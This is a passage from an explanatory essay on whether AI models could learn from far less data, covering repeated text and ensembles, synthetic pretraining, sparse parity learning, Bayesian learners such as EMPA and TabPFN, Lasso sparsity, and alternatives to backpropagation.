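A larger model with better settings cuts the data needed 2.3-fold before it repeats any text, so repetition and ensembling account for only part of the total. We can't compare the 12.9-fold saving directly with the 5.17-fold of Kim and colleagues, because they measured against an ordinary recipe that already repeated its data. To get the result in the last row, the network had to process 96 billion tokens, about 75 times as many as nanochat needs for the same loss.

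On three benchmarks, the average saving was 16-fold. This figure is less certain because the baseline's average score rises by only about two points between 1 billion and 1.8 billion tokens, and the error on each test is about one point.

The Slowrun is a useful test of human-like efficiency because its 100 million tokens are close to the number of words a 13-year-old has heard. The best ensemble answered 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science where guessing gives about 25%. Even nearly a thousand passes over the text did not produce a child's knowledge of science. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because children have also seen and handled many of the things these questions are about.

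### Can synthetic data help?

Another way to use more computation is to have a model write new training text based on existing text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a collection and trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other. They then used this model to write new documents about the same ideas and added them to the training text. The aim is to capture connections between documents that ordinary training may miss because it treats each one separately.

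Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion training tokens. Its improvement in question answering over simply repeating the text was up to about 60% of what 20 times as much distinct text would have given. Each further increase in data helps less than the last, so this isn't equivalent to having 12 times as much text. The comparison matched the number of training tokens but not the total computation.

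The extra computation can be large. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that a similar method took 5 times as much computation as plain repetition for a model with 400 million parameters, and 2.6 times as much for one with 1.1 billion. The ratio falls because the same small model can write the text for a larger one.

Synthetic data can help train a language model even when it contains no language. In *Training language models via neural cellular automata* (2026), Lee, Han and colleagues first trained a language model on grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. To predict the next state of a grid, the model has to work out the rule from the earlier states. After about 160 million tokens of this training, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from random parameters. Training on the grids even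 prepared the model better than training on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The benefit was mostly in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, so the model seems to have learned a general skill for finding and applying rules.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) casts doubt on whether this is a good use of computation. It tested several kinds of artificial data, including cellular automata, and found that they could help when they were added on top of the usual training. When total computation was fixed, however, training on ordinary text was always at least as good for predicting text, even if the text had to be repeated. Artificial data did improve some results on grammar. These experiments were small, but they suggest that a company short of text should try repeating the text it has before it tries artificial data.

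### Do these savings multiply?

Multiplying the sevenfold limit for size by the 5.17-fold and 12.9-fold savings counts the same improvements several times, because Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun entrants both use large models, heavy weight decay, repetition and ensembles. This repeated counting gives about 470, close to the low end of the human advantage.

Some methods give further gains when combined. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that rephrased documents lowered the projected loss of an ensemble by at least 0.12. Training on text from an earlier copy of the model improved a single model but not an ensemble, probably because this training and ensembling do much the same thing. Nobody has published a test of all these methods together, so their combined saving is unknown.

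It is also unknown whether the savings would hold for the largest models. Kim and colleagues tested datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens and found about a fivefold saving at every size. Their fitted curves suggest the saving would stay constant with more data, but leading models use at least 6,000 times as much data as the largest dataset they tested. Even if a tenfold saving held at that scale, a model that now needs 100 trillion tokens would need 10 trillion, still 50,000 times the number of words an adult has taken in.

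### Would a huge network trained on little text learn like a person?

Gwern's 2026 essay proposes a much more extreme use of size. Its premise is that today's networks stop at the first good solution they find, which relies on memorized details and shortcuts. A simpler and more general solution may exist, but a network might have to get worse for a while before reaching it.

In small experiments, a network trained on simple arithmetic first memorizes its examples and fails on new problems. Much later in training, it sometimes begins to solve new problems because it has found a method that works for all of them. Researchers call this grokking, and weight decay makes it more likely.

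Gwern would try to produce the same change in a language model, using a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps more than 100 trillion. The network would train on only about 100 million words, carefully filtered for quality and variety. The learning rate would rise and fall repeatedly, as in *q0*, to push the network out of one solution and into another. Gwern expects such a model to remember few facts and do badly on standard tests for most of its training, then generalize much better than current models.

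Nobody has tested this at the proposed size. The computation is feasible, since one pass over 100 million words with 100 trillion parameters would take about a quarter of the computation that trained GPT-3. But the network would be hard to handle because its parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at 16 bits each.

The evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues showed that very large models can keep improving with little training text if the weight decay is strong enough. Mandal and colleagues got good results from a cyclical learning rate, but the individual networks got worse after many cycles. Much of their gain came from combining networks, whereas Gwern's proposal requires a single network to reach a better solution. Their models also had only 18 parameters per training token, while Gwern's largest would have about 750,000.

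Gwern suggests starting with small tests. One is to train a model on arithmetic and measure it only on the hardest problems, such as those with more digits than it saw in training. The cyclical method should improve faster with scale than ordinary training, even if it starts worse. Researchers should also be able to find a genuine arithmetic procedure inside the network. Another test is whether a small image classifier trained this way resists adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool it. Ordinary small classifiers are easy to fool, so a large improvement would be hard to explain as better memorization.

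A failure would be harder to interpret, because Gwern expects poor results until late in training and thinks standard tests may miss the benefit. Researchers would therefore need to choose the tests and the amount of training in advance. Success on arithmetic wouldn't show that the method works for language, because arithmetic has a short, exact procedure, unlike most of what people know. The most useful language experiment would use both methods to train models of increasing size on the same 100 million words, then compare them on difficult new problems. If the cyclical models kept improving after the ordinary ones had leveled off, Patel's limit would not apply to them, even though they would still be learning by gradient descent.

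## Is gradient descent wasteful, and would Bayesian learning need less data?

A training set can contain enough information to settle a question even if the learning method can't extract it. Bigger models and repeated text have closed only part of the data gap, so gradient descent itself is an obvious possible cause of the rest. On one well-studied artificial problem, it seems to need far more examples than it takes to determine the answer. The usual alternative is Bayesian learning, which keeps many candidate explanations and weighs each one against the evidence. It can learn from very few examples, but someone has to supply the candidates, and a computer has to evaluate them.

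### How many examples does a hidden rule need?

Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits, labeled 1 if three particular bits contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The learner knows that the rule has this form, but not which three bits matter. Computer scientists call finding the rule from examples "learning a sparse parity".

There are 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 ways to choose three bits from 100. A wrong choice predicts each label correctly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 18 examples, about 0.6 wrong candidates remain on average (161,699 / 2^18). After 25 examples, the chance that any remain is below 0.5%. Checking every candidate against 25 examples takes about 4 million simple tests, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

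Neural networks can learn such rules too, but they need many more examples. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of networks on strings of up to 30 bits, where only two to four bits affected the answer. With a suitable learning rate, every kind of network solved every problem at least some of the time within 100,000 steps. The number of steps needed grew as a power of the string's length, with a higher exponent when more bits affected the answer.

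Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed a formula for this growth. If *k* of *n* bits matter, a network that sees each example only once needs on the order of *n*^(*k*−1) examples. They proved a version of this for a restricted class of functions and networks. For networks that reuse their examples, they conjectured *n*^(*k*/2).

| Relevant bits out of 100 | Candidate rules | Enough in principle | Growth formula, each example used once | Growth formula, examples reused |
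| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4,950 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 18 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 22 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 5 | 75 million | 27 | 100 million | 100,000 |

The last two columns show how fast the requirement grows. They aren't measured counts, and a real network might need several times more or fewer examples, but no plausible constant factor would close the gap between 10,000 and 18.

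### Why does gradient descent need so many?

Gradient descent relies on small changes that make the answer slightly better. In this problem, a nearly correct rule is no better than a completely wrong one. If bits 3, 17 and 58 determine the label, a rule that uses bits 3, 17 and 59 predicts it correctly half the time, and so does a rule that uses three unrelated bits.

A network still gets a faint hint about which bits matter, because its random starting parameters correlate slightly with every possible rule. According to Abbe and colleagues, the hint for a relevant bit is about *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2). With three relevant bits out of 100, that is 1/100, compared with 1/10,000 for an irrelevant bit. Averaging over *m* examples leaves random noise of about 1/√*m*, so reducing the noise to 1/100 takes about 10,000 examples, which matches the formula.

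Barak and colleagues found that a network's error usually stays near 50% for a long time, then falls suddenly. During the plateau, the parameters connected to the relevant bits are already growing. None of a million runs finished unusually early, so training isn't just a random search that ends when it happens to hit the answer.

Barak and colleagues found that gradient descent comes close to the theoretical limit on this task for methods that learn only from noisy averages over examples. To do much better, a method has to combine individual examples more precisely. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, does this by treating each example as an equation. It can usually find the relevant bits from slightly more than 100 examples, however many bits are relevant.

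But elimination fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong. Computer scientists believe that every method then needs an amount of computation that grows roughly as *n*^*k*, so part of the difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than from gradient descent. Trying every candidate still works with few examples. This takes little computation for three relevant bits, but for ten there are 17 trillion candidates.

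### Does natural data hide its rules this well?

Most rules in natural data are probably easier to find, because partial knowledge usually helps. For example, a model that has learned only that a sentence's subject is plural can already predict the verb better.

Abbe and colleagues showed how much partial knowledge can matter. They write each bit as +1 or −1, so that multiplying bits gives their parity. If the target is *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄, the network has to find all four bits at once, which takes on the order of a million steps for strings of 100 bits. Now suppose the target is this sum:

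*z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄

The same four bits matter, but the network needs only about 100 steps, up to a constant. It can find the bits one at a time, because finding each one makes the next detectable. Abbe and colleagues call this a staircase. The largest "leap" determines the difficulty, where a leap is the number of new bits the network has to find at once.

In one experiment, a network trained on 100-bit strings learned a target made of four terms, which involved 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. It learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each new one. The largest leap was five bits, from 9 to 14. By the same formula, a network that had to find all 14 bits without the shorter terms would need about 10^26 steps.

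Worked solutions can create such stairs. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that transformers can learn parities when their training includes the intermediate steps. A larger network can also often learn from fewer examples, according to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025).

Some natural problems may still resemble a hidden parity. For example, a program might crash only when three particular settings are on together, and each setting might look harmless by itself. Barak and colleagues left open how often tasks in language or programming contain parts like this. The parity problem therefore shows that gradient descent can waste most of the information in its data, but not how much it wastes on text. The waste can't be enormous for grammar, because the BabyLM models learned much of it from about as many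 words as a child hears.

### How does a Bayesian learner decide?

Bayes' rule says how strongly to believe a hypothesis after seeing some data:

belief after the data ∝ prior belief × probability of the data if the hypothesis is true

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the learner divides each result by the total for all hypotheses.

The number game, devised by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, shows how Bayesian learning can work from a few examples. A computer picks a secret rule about the numbers from 1 to 100 and shows the player a few numbers that satisfy it, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people conclude that the rule is "powers of two", although "even numbers" also fits all four examples.

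If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence for all the examples to be powers of two. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, so the chance of drawing any particular one is 1 in 50. There are only six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so each has a 1 in 6 chance. The first example favors "powers of two" by only about 8 to 1, but four examples together favor it by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1.

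This reasoning also has a danger, because even narrower rules fit the examples better. "Only 2, 8, 16 and 64" fits best of all, and a learner who chose it would merely have memorized the data. The prior prevents this. The priors in this table are made up for illustration:

| Rule | Numbers that satisfy it | Fit, relative to "even" | Prior, relative to "even" | Fit × prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
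| Even numbers | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 4,800 | 1/10 | 480 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 24,000 | 1/10,000 | 2.4 |

If these were the only rules, "powers of two" would have a probability of about 99%. To predict whether 32 satisfies the secret rule, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the rules that include 32, rather than committing to the most probable rule.

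The calculation also assumes that the computer drew its examples at random from the numbers that satisfy the rule. If the player had chosen the numbers and the computer had only answered yes or no, "even numbers" would predict four yeses just as well as "powers of two". The 4,800-to-1 advantage would disappear, and only the priors would separate the two rules.

The strongest argument for Bayesian learning is that no other method makes better predictions on average from the same data if the prior correctly describes which problems the learner will meet. This advantage depends on the prior, because a learner that gave the hypothesis "powers of two" no prior weight would never find it.

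Ordinary training also has priors, but they are implicit in the network's architecture, starting parameters and training settings. Weight decay, for example, works like a prior that favors small parameters, which may be why it helps so much when data is scarce.

### What would the ideal learner look like?

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, described an ideal Bayesian learner in the early 1960s. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, so nobody has to choose a list of rules for it. A program *L* bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner discards every program whose output contradicts the data, then predicts by combining those that remain.

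A short argument shows how little data this would take. Suppose some program of *K* bits generates the data exactly, and the learner always predicts whichever next bit has more weight behind it:

1. In a suitable encoding, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.
2. When a prediction is wrong, the programs behind it held at least half of the remaining weight, and the learner discards them all.
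3. After *m* mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2^−*m*.
4. The correct program is never discarded, so the remaining weight is always at least 2^−*K*.
5. The learner therefore makes at most *K* mistakes.

If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, an ideal learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence continues, so it needs little data when the world is simple. But much of what people know can't be generated by a short program. No learner could work out the capital of Australia from the rules of English, for example, so even an ideal one would have to read many facts.

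Nobody can build this learner, because it would have to compute what every program outputs. Some programs run for a long time before printing the next bit, while others run forever and print nothing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually stop, so the learner has no reliable way to determine whether a program that is still running will ever print the next bit.

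A time limit for each program would solve that problem, but the search would still take far too long. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, so a computer that tested a billion billion a second would need about 40,000 years to test them all, and most useful programs are far longer. The prior also depends on the programming language, because an idea that takes 20 bits in one language may take 2,000 in another. Practical Bayesian systems make the search manageable by using a language in which the right answers are short.

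### How much did the successful systems know in advance?

The best-known example is Bayesian program learning, which Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2015. It learned handwritten characters from a single example each. The system represented each character as a small drawing program made of pen strokes, parts of strokes, and rules for joining them. Given one image, it searched for programs likely to have produced that image.

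In the main test, the system was given one example of each of 20 unfamiliar characters from the same alphabet, then had to match a new drawing to the right one. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a standard neural network. It could also draw new versions of a character, and most judges couldn't tell these from human drawings.

Much of this success came from the prior. Lake and colleagues built into the system the idea that people make characters with pen strokes, and it learned what strokes usually look like from recordings of people drawing 30 other alphabets. When they disrupted that learned knowledge, the error rate rose to more than 10%. A single example was enough for a new character because the system had already seen many thousands of drawings.

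A later system, EMPA, applied Bayesian learning to video games. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) described it in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* and called their approach theory-based reinforcement learning. EMPA starts with the notions of objects, agents, goals and collisions. From a few minutes of play, it works out rules such as "touching a red block is fatal" or "the key opens the door". Then it plans by simulating the game under its most probable set of rules. It also experiments deliberately, by trying to cause contact between objects it hasn't yet seen touch.

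Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 simple games. Every object appeared as a plain colored block, so nobody could recognize a key or a monster by sight. Their efficiency measure combined the share of levels won and how few actions that took. On 79 of the games, EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people. DDQN, a standard deep RL method that starts without this knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

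In one game, the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN needed 250,000 steps to solve the first two and had not solved the other three after a million.

This difference comes more from the language of EMPA's game descriptions than from Bayes' rule. That language was a subset of the one the games were written in, and EMPA's prior gave every description the same weight. For a game with ten kinds of objects, the language allows about 3.6 × 10^37 descriptions, but about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick one. EMPA also received a list of the objects and their positions, so it never had to learn to see.

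EMPA's methods of exploring and planning also mattered a great deal. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its deliberate experiments with mostly random ones, or removed parts of its planner, EMPA failed to win many games, about as many as DDQN did. Exploration and planning also use the built-in knowledge, because EMPA can look for new collisions only if the concept of a collision is already built in.

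No test replaced EMPA's Bayesian inference with gradient descent while keeping its built-in knowledge, so we can't say exactly how much the inference contributed. I'd guess most of the thousandfold advantage came from the built-in knowledge and the planning that used it. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in worlds that fit its language less closely. They also acknowledge that systems with less built-in structure might match its performance.

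### Can gradient descent produce a Bayesian learner?

A network can acquire a prior through training, without anyone building Bayes' rule into it. For example, a network could train on millions of rounds of the number game. In each round, a program picks a rule according to the prior, then draws four numbers that satisfy it. The network receives the four numbers and predicts whether a fifth number, such as 32, also satisfies the rule.

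Suppose the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 have come up in 1,000 games, and 32 satisfied the rule in 993 of them. Predicting a 99.3% chance that 32 satisfies the rule then gives the lowest average loss. Bayes' rule gives the same probability for the rules in the table above. A network that minimizes its loss over enough games must therefore approximate Bayesian predictions.

TabPFN uses this method for tables of data, such as medical records with one row per patient. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates tables from random networks of cause and effect. They trained a transformer to predict hidden values in about 100 million of these artificial tables. Given a real table, the trained model reads all the rows and fills in the missing values in one pass, without changing its parameters.

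On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN classified more accurately in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight ordinary graphics cards. This is good evidence that gradient descent can produce a learner that does well with little data, if someone can write a program that generates suitable practice problems.

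The advantage shrinks when there is plenty of real data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares a later version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost, an older method based on decision trees. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher on two small medical tables (0.842 to 0.828 for diabetes and 0.901 to 0.885 for heart disease), but these gaps are within the margin of error. On two large collections of intensive-care records, TabPFN-3 scored clearly lower (0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792).

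The newest version handles up to a million rows, compared with a thousand for the first. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the model ranks first on several broad benchmarks. But ordinary networks, tuned for each table, still do best on large tables, on predictions about later periods, and on predictions about groups missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital. The developers improved the model partly by adjusting the program that generates the artificial tables, so people still design the prior, but by choosing practice data instead of writing down probabilities.

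### Can a network learn a prior for language?

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried a similar idea with language. They started from a Bayesian model that learns artificial languages, such as "one or more copies of AB", and favors those with short definitions. Then they used it to train a network:

1. The Bayesian model's prior generates a random artificial language.
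2. A copy of the network trains on some strings from that language.
3. The copy takes a test on other strings from it.
4. The training program adjusts the original network's starting parameters so that the next copy will learn better.

After 25,000 rounds, they tested the network on 56 languages it hadn't seen. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while an identical network with random starting parameters needed about ten times as many. It was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days.

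The benefit almost disappeared on real English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words parents had spoken to their children, which was too much text for the Bayesian model to process. The network with the learned prior reached a perplexity of 19.67, and the ordinary one reached 19.75. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point. The gain was sometimes larger with less text, most of all for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the data, whose perplexity fell from 57.4 to 51.2. A prior that favors simple patterns of letters apparently helps little with learning English.

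Even the result on artificial languages is disputed. Well and colleagues (2026) argue in a published comment that the method gives the network a good starting point but not a prior, which would keep restraining the network throughout training. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network began to memorize the examples, and its predictions for new strings got worse.

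They also tested whether the network had learned exact rules. In one of the languages, every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As each, the network correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 As, but predicted the end too early for longer strings. The Bayesian model found the exact rule, which works at any length. This type of network can represent exact counting, so the failure came from how it learned. It still generalized usefully to strings more than twice as long as its training examples, but without finding the rule.

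### Is ordinary training already Bayesian?

Ordinary gradient descent may be closer to Bayesian learning than it looks. If we set a network's parameters at random many times and kept only the rare networks that labeled every training example correctly, those networks would be a perfect Bayesian sample, with a prior that comes from the architecture. This method would take far too long to use, but we can compare real training with it.

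In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison on small yes-or-no tasks, such as classifying images of digits or film reviews. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same examples and counted how often the networks gave each set of answers to new questions. Then they estimated how often random sampling would have produced the same answers. The frequencies matched closely. Both methods strongly favored simple functions that also did well on new examples, so the preference seems to come mostly from the architecture and not from gradient descent.

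If this were true in general, gradient descent would already use its data about as well as Bayes' rule allows for a given architecture. Looking for a better method of inference would then be a mistake, and only a better prior would save much data.

However, the match is probably looser for large networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strict claim "likely false" for real-world networks. Gradient descent with carefully added noise does sample correctly in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. The variant of gradient descent also matters. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), plain gradient descent separated two artificial groups of points with a straight line, while Adam, the variant most companies use, found a more accurate curve.

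The hidden parity is another exception. Barak and colleagues point out that a random network has almost no chance of being close to the right rule, and that this chance shrinks exponentially as the strings get longer. Gradient descent finds the rule much sooner than random sampling would, so it must work differently.

### Has any Bayesian method worked as broadly as a language model?

No Bayesian system with a hand-built prior has come close to the breadth of a large language model. Lake and colleagues' system handles handwritten characters, and EMPA handles simple games. *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (Ellis, Albright and colleagues, 2022) addresses theories of language, which is still far from writing an essay or fixing a program. People have had to design a new set of building blocks for each subject. Nobody knows how to write down a set that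 covers law, cooking and software, and a language general enough to express all of them would make the search for the right hypothesis much harder.

Learned priors avoid the slow search because the network does most of the computation in advance. They also fit the wide reading of scaling because they are trained by gradient descent, whereas a system like EMPA does not fit it. Griffiths et al. (2024) argue that Bayesian inference and neural networks are complementary. Bayes' rule describes which conclusions a learner should draw from its prior and its data, and a neural network is one way to compute them.

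The remaining problem is finding practice data for a prior as broad as a person's. TabPFN shows that artificial data can be enough when all the problems have the same form. Artificial data has helped much less with language. It barely improved McCoy and Griffiths' network on English, and training on cellular automata made a language model learn only about one and a half times faster.

Pretraining on text is the only method so far that has given a machine a prior broad enough for general use. Researchers have proposed that language models do a kind of Bayesian inference when they learn from examples in their input. But building that prior takes trillions of tokens, and Bayesian learning was supposed to avoid the need for so much data.

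## Would sparse or brain-like learning need less data?

People acquire broad knowledge from far less text than pretraining uses, so some researchers look to the brain for a better way to learn. The brain is sparse, meaning that little of it is active at any moment. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cites an estimate that a typical connection between neurons carries a signal only once every one to ten seconds. By contrast, an ordinary language model uses nearly all its parameters for every token.

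But "sparse" has at least four meanings, and only the first comes with a clear theorem about data:

| What is sparse | Example | What it can save |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant causes | Ten genes out of 10,000 affect blood pressure | Data, under certain conditions |
| Active units | A model uses 4% of its parameters for each token | Computation |
| Connections | Engineers delete most of a trained network's connections | Memory and computation |
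| Parameters changed per update | Training on a new task changes 1% of the parameters | Possibly old skills that the new training would erase |

### When does sparsity save data?

Suppose a hospital measures the activity of 10,000 genes in each patient, and blood pressure is a weighted sum of ten of them, plus noise. Ordinary regression must estimate 10,000 weights, so it needs at least 10,000 patients. A researcher who already knew the ten genes would need only a few dozen.

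A researcher who knows only that about ten genes matter can also manage with few patients. There are about 2.7 × 10^33 ways to choose ten genes from 10,000, but 112 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right set. The number of examples needed grows roughly as *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of features and *k* is the number that matter. Here that is 10 × ln(1,000), or about 70, times a constant that depends on the noise and the method.

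The standard method is the Lasso, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets small weights to exactly zero. Suppose that fitting without a penalty gives weights of 0.90 and 0.05 for two unrelated genes. A Lasso penalty of 0.1 changes them to 0.80 and 0. Weight decay of similar strength changes them to about 0.82 and 0.045, so the second gene stays in the model.

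Wainwright's *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* proves how many examples the Lasso needs. For independent, normally distributed features, *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) gives the threshold as 2*k* ln(*n* − *k*), or about 184 patients here. As problems get larger, the chance of finding exactly the right features approaches 100% above the threshold and zero below it.

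Plain gradient descent does much worse on the same 184 patients. If all the weights start at zero, it ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads a little weight over all 10,000 genes. On average, each relevant gene gets only 1.8% of its true weight (184/10,000), so the model is almost useless for new patients. Adding the Lasso's penalty fixes this, and it still counts as scaling in the wide sense because it only changes the objective.

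The theorem applies only if the answer is a weighted sum of the features and the relevant weights are large enough to stand out from the noise. The irrelevant features also can't be too closely correlated with the relevant ones. If two genes always rise and fall together, no method can determine from this data which one matters.

Even the Lasso doesn't use all the information in the data. *Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression. Algorithmic Barriers and a Local Search Algorithm* (2017) considers the special case in which every relevant feature has the same known weight. If the noise varies as much as one gene's contribution, the paper's formula implies that about 60 patients are enough in principle, a third of the number the Lasso needs. But finding the genes from so few patients could require checking a huge number of the 2.7 × 10^33 possible combinations.

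The most important condition is that the list of features already includes the relevant ones. The hidden parity problem is also sparse, since only three of the 100 bits matter, but the Lasso can't solve it from the bits alone because no single bit predicts the answer. If someone adds all 161,700 products of three bits as features, only one of them matters, and the same formula gives about 24 examples. Nobody can write such a list for language, so a network has to learn useful features from the data, and the theorem doesn't cover how much data that takes.

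### Do networks with few active parts need less data?

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts to use. Kimi K3 uses about 4% of its parameters for each token, which takes about 27 times less computation than using all of them.

Using only a few experts for each token doesn't by itself save data, because an expert isn't trained on the tokens that skip it. If a model has 64 experts and uses two for each token, each expert trains on only about a thirty-second of the text. The design can help indirectly, because a company can use the saved computation to add parameters, but under the Chinchilla scaling law even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of seven.

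Networks with few connections have a similar problem. Engineers can often delete most of a trained network's connections with little loss of accuracy, but they usually find out which ones to delete by training the full network first, so deleting them doesn't save any of the data used in that training.

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that isolates the effect of sparse activity or connections on learning from little text. A good test would train sparse and dense networks with the same total number of parameters on the same 100 million words, and tune both equally well. The NanoGPT Slowrun greatly reduced the data needed by using bigger models, repeated text and ensembles, so its results don't show whether sparsity helps.

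### Can a network learn without backpropagation?

Backpropagation requires information that a neuron may not have. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by *a* = 1 and then by *b* = 3, the slope for *a* depends on the value of *b*, so adjusting the first connection requires the exact strength of the second. Neurons have no obvious way to get this information, and researchers have proposed several learning rules that rely mostly on local information.

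Predictive coding lets the values inside the network change before the connections do. For an input of 2, the small network predicts a middle value of 2 and then an output of 6, but the right answer is 10. Learning takes three steps:

1. Fix the output at 10 and let the middle value settle where the sum of the squared prediction errors is smallest, which is 3.2.
2. Measure the error at each connection. The first predicted 2 instead of 3.2, an error of 1.2. The second now predicts 9.6 instead of 10, an error of 0.4.
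3. Change each parameter in proportion to its own error times its own input. This gives 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 for *a*, and 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.28 for *b*.

With a multiple of 0.1, *a* becomes 1.24, *b* becomes 3.128, and the output rises from 6 to about 7.8. The updates in step 3 are local, but the settling in step 1 still sends the error back through *b*, so this simple version only partly solves the problem.

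Equilibrium propagation trains a network by letting it settle twice, first with only the input fixed and then with a weak force also pulling the output toward the right answer. Each connection changes according to how much the joint activity of its two neurons differed between the two rounds. As the pull gets weaker, these changes approach the slopes that gradient descent uses.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed the forward-forward method in 2022. It runs the network forward on real data and then on fake data, such as an image with the wrong label. Each layer learns separately to be very active for real data and less active for fake data, so no error has to travel backward.

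These methods work on small problems. In Hinton's tests, forward-forward roughly matched backpropagation on handwritten digits and did somewhat worse on small photographs. Equilibrium propagation has matched backpropagation on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with the pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. By 2025, researchers had trained predictive coding networks more than 100 layers deep, but on simple image tasks. Nobody has trained a leading language model with any of the three. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) points out that many such methods run the network repeatedly before each update or need helper networks, and concludes that they don't match backpropagation on the largest workloads.

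There is also little reason to expect these rules to save much data, because a rule that closely approximates gradient descent should learn about the same things from the same examples. Predictive coding may be a partial exception, because it approximates gradient descent less closely. Yuhang Song and colleagues reported in 2024 that predictive coding beat backpropagation on some small image tasks when examples were few or arrived one at a time. That is encouraging, but nobody has shown a saving close to a thousandfold.

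### Is backpropagation better than the brain's method?

Hinton noted that GPT-4 had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet knew far more facts than any one person. Gwern quotes his conclusion in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*: "So maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us."

Hinton's comparison is about how much knowledge each connection holds, not how much a learner gets from each example. A brain has plenty of connections and little experience, so there was no strong evolutionary pressure to pack knowledge tightly. For most of their history, language models have had plenty of text and relatively few parameters. Backpropagation could therefore be better at storing knowledge compactly, while the brain is better at learning from few examples.

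Models can also learn some things from very little data. Gwern points out that GPT-3 could memorize whole pages after training on them once, which almost nobody can do without special techniques. People remember less of the text but often apply its ideas better. If that is the main difference, a replacement for backpropagation would have to improve generalization, because memorizing more of each page wouldn't help.

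### Did evolution supply better goals?

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organization Convergent Research and used to work at Google DeepMind, suspects that the brain's advantage comes from what it trains itself to do, and thinks AI researchers have looked for that advantage in the wrong place. Evolution may have given the brain many objectives, each for a particular region and stage of development, whereas a language model mostly has one simple objective. He told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that the cortex might learn with "crappy versions of backprop".

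In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone builds on Byrnes's theory that the brain has two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and produces rewards and reflexes.

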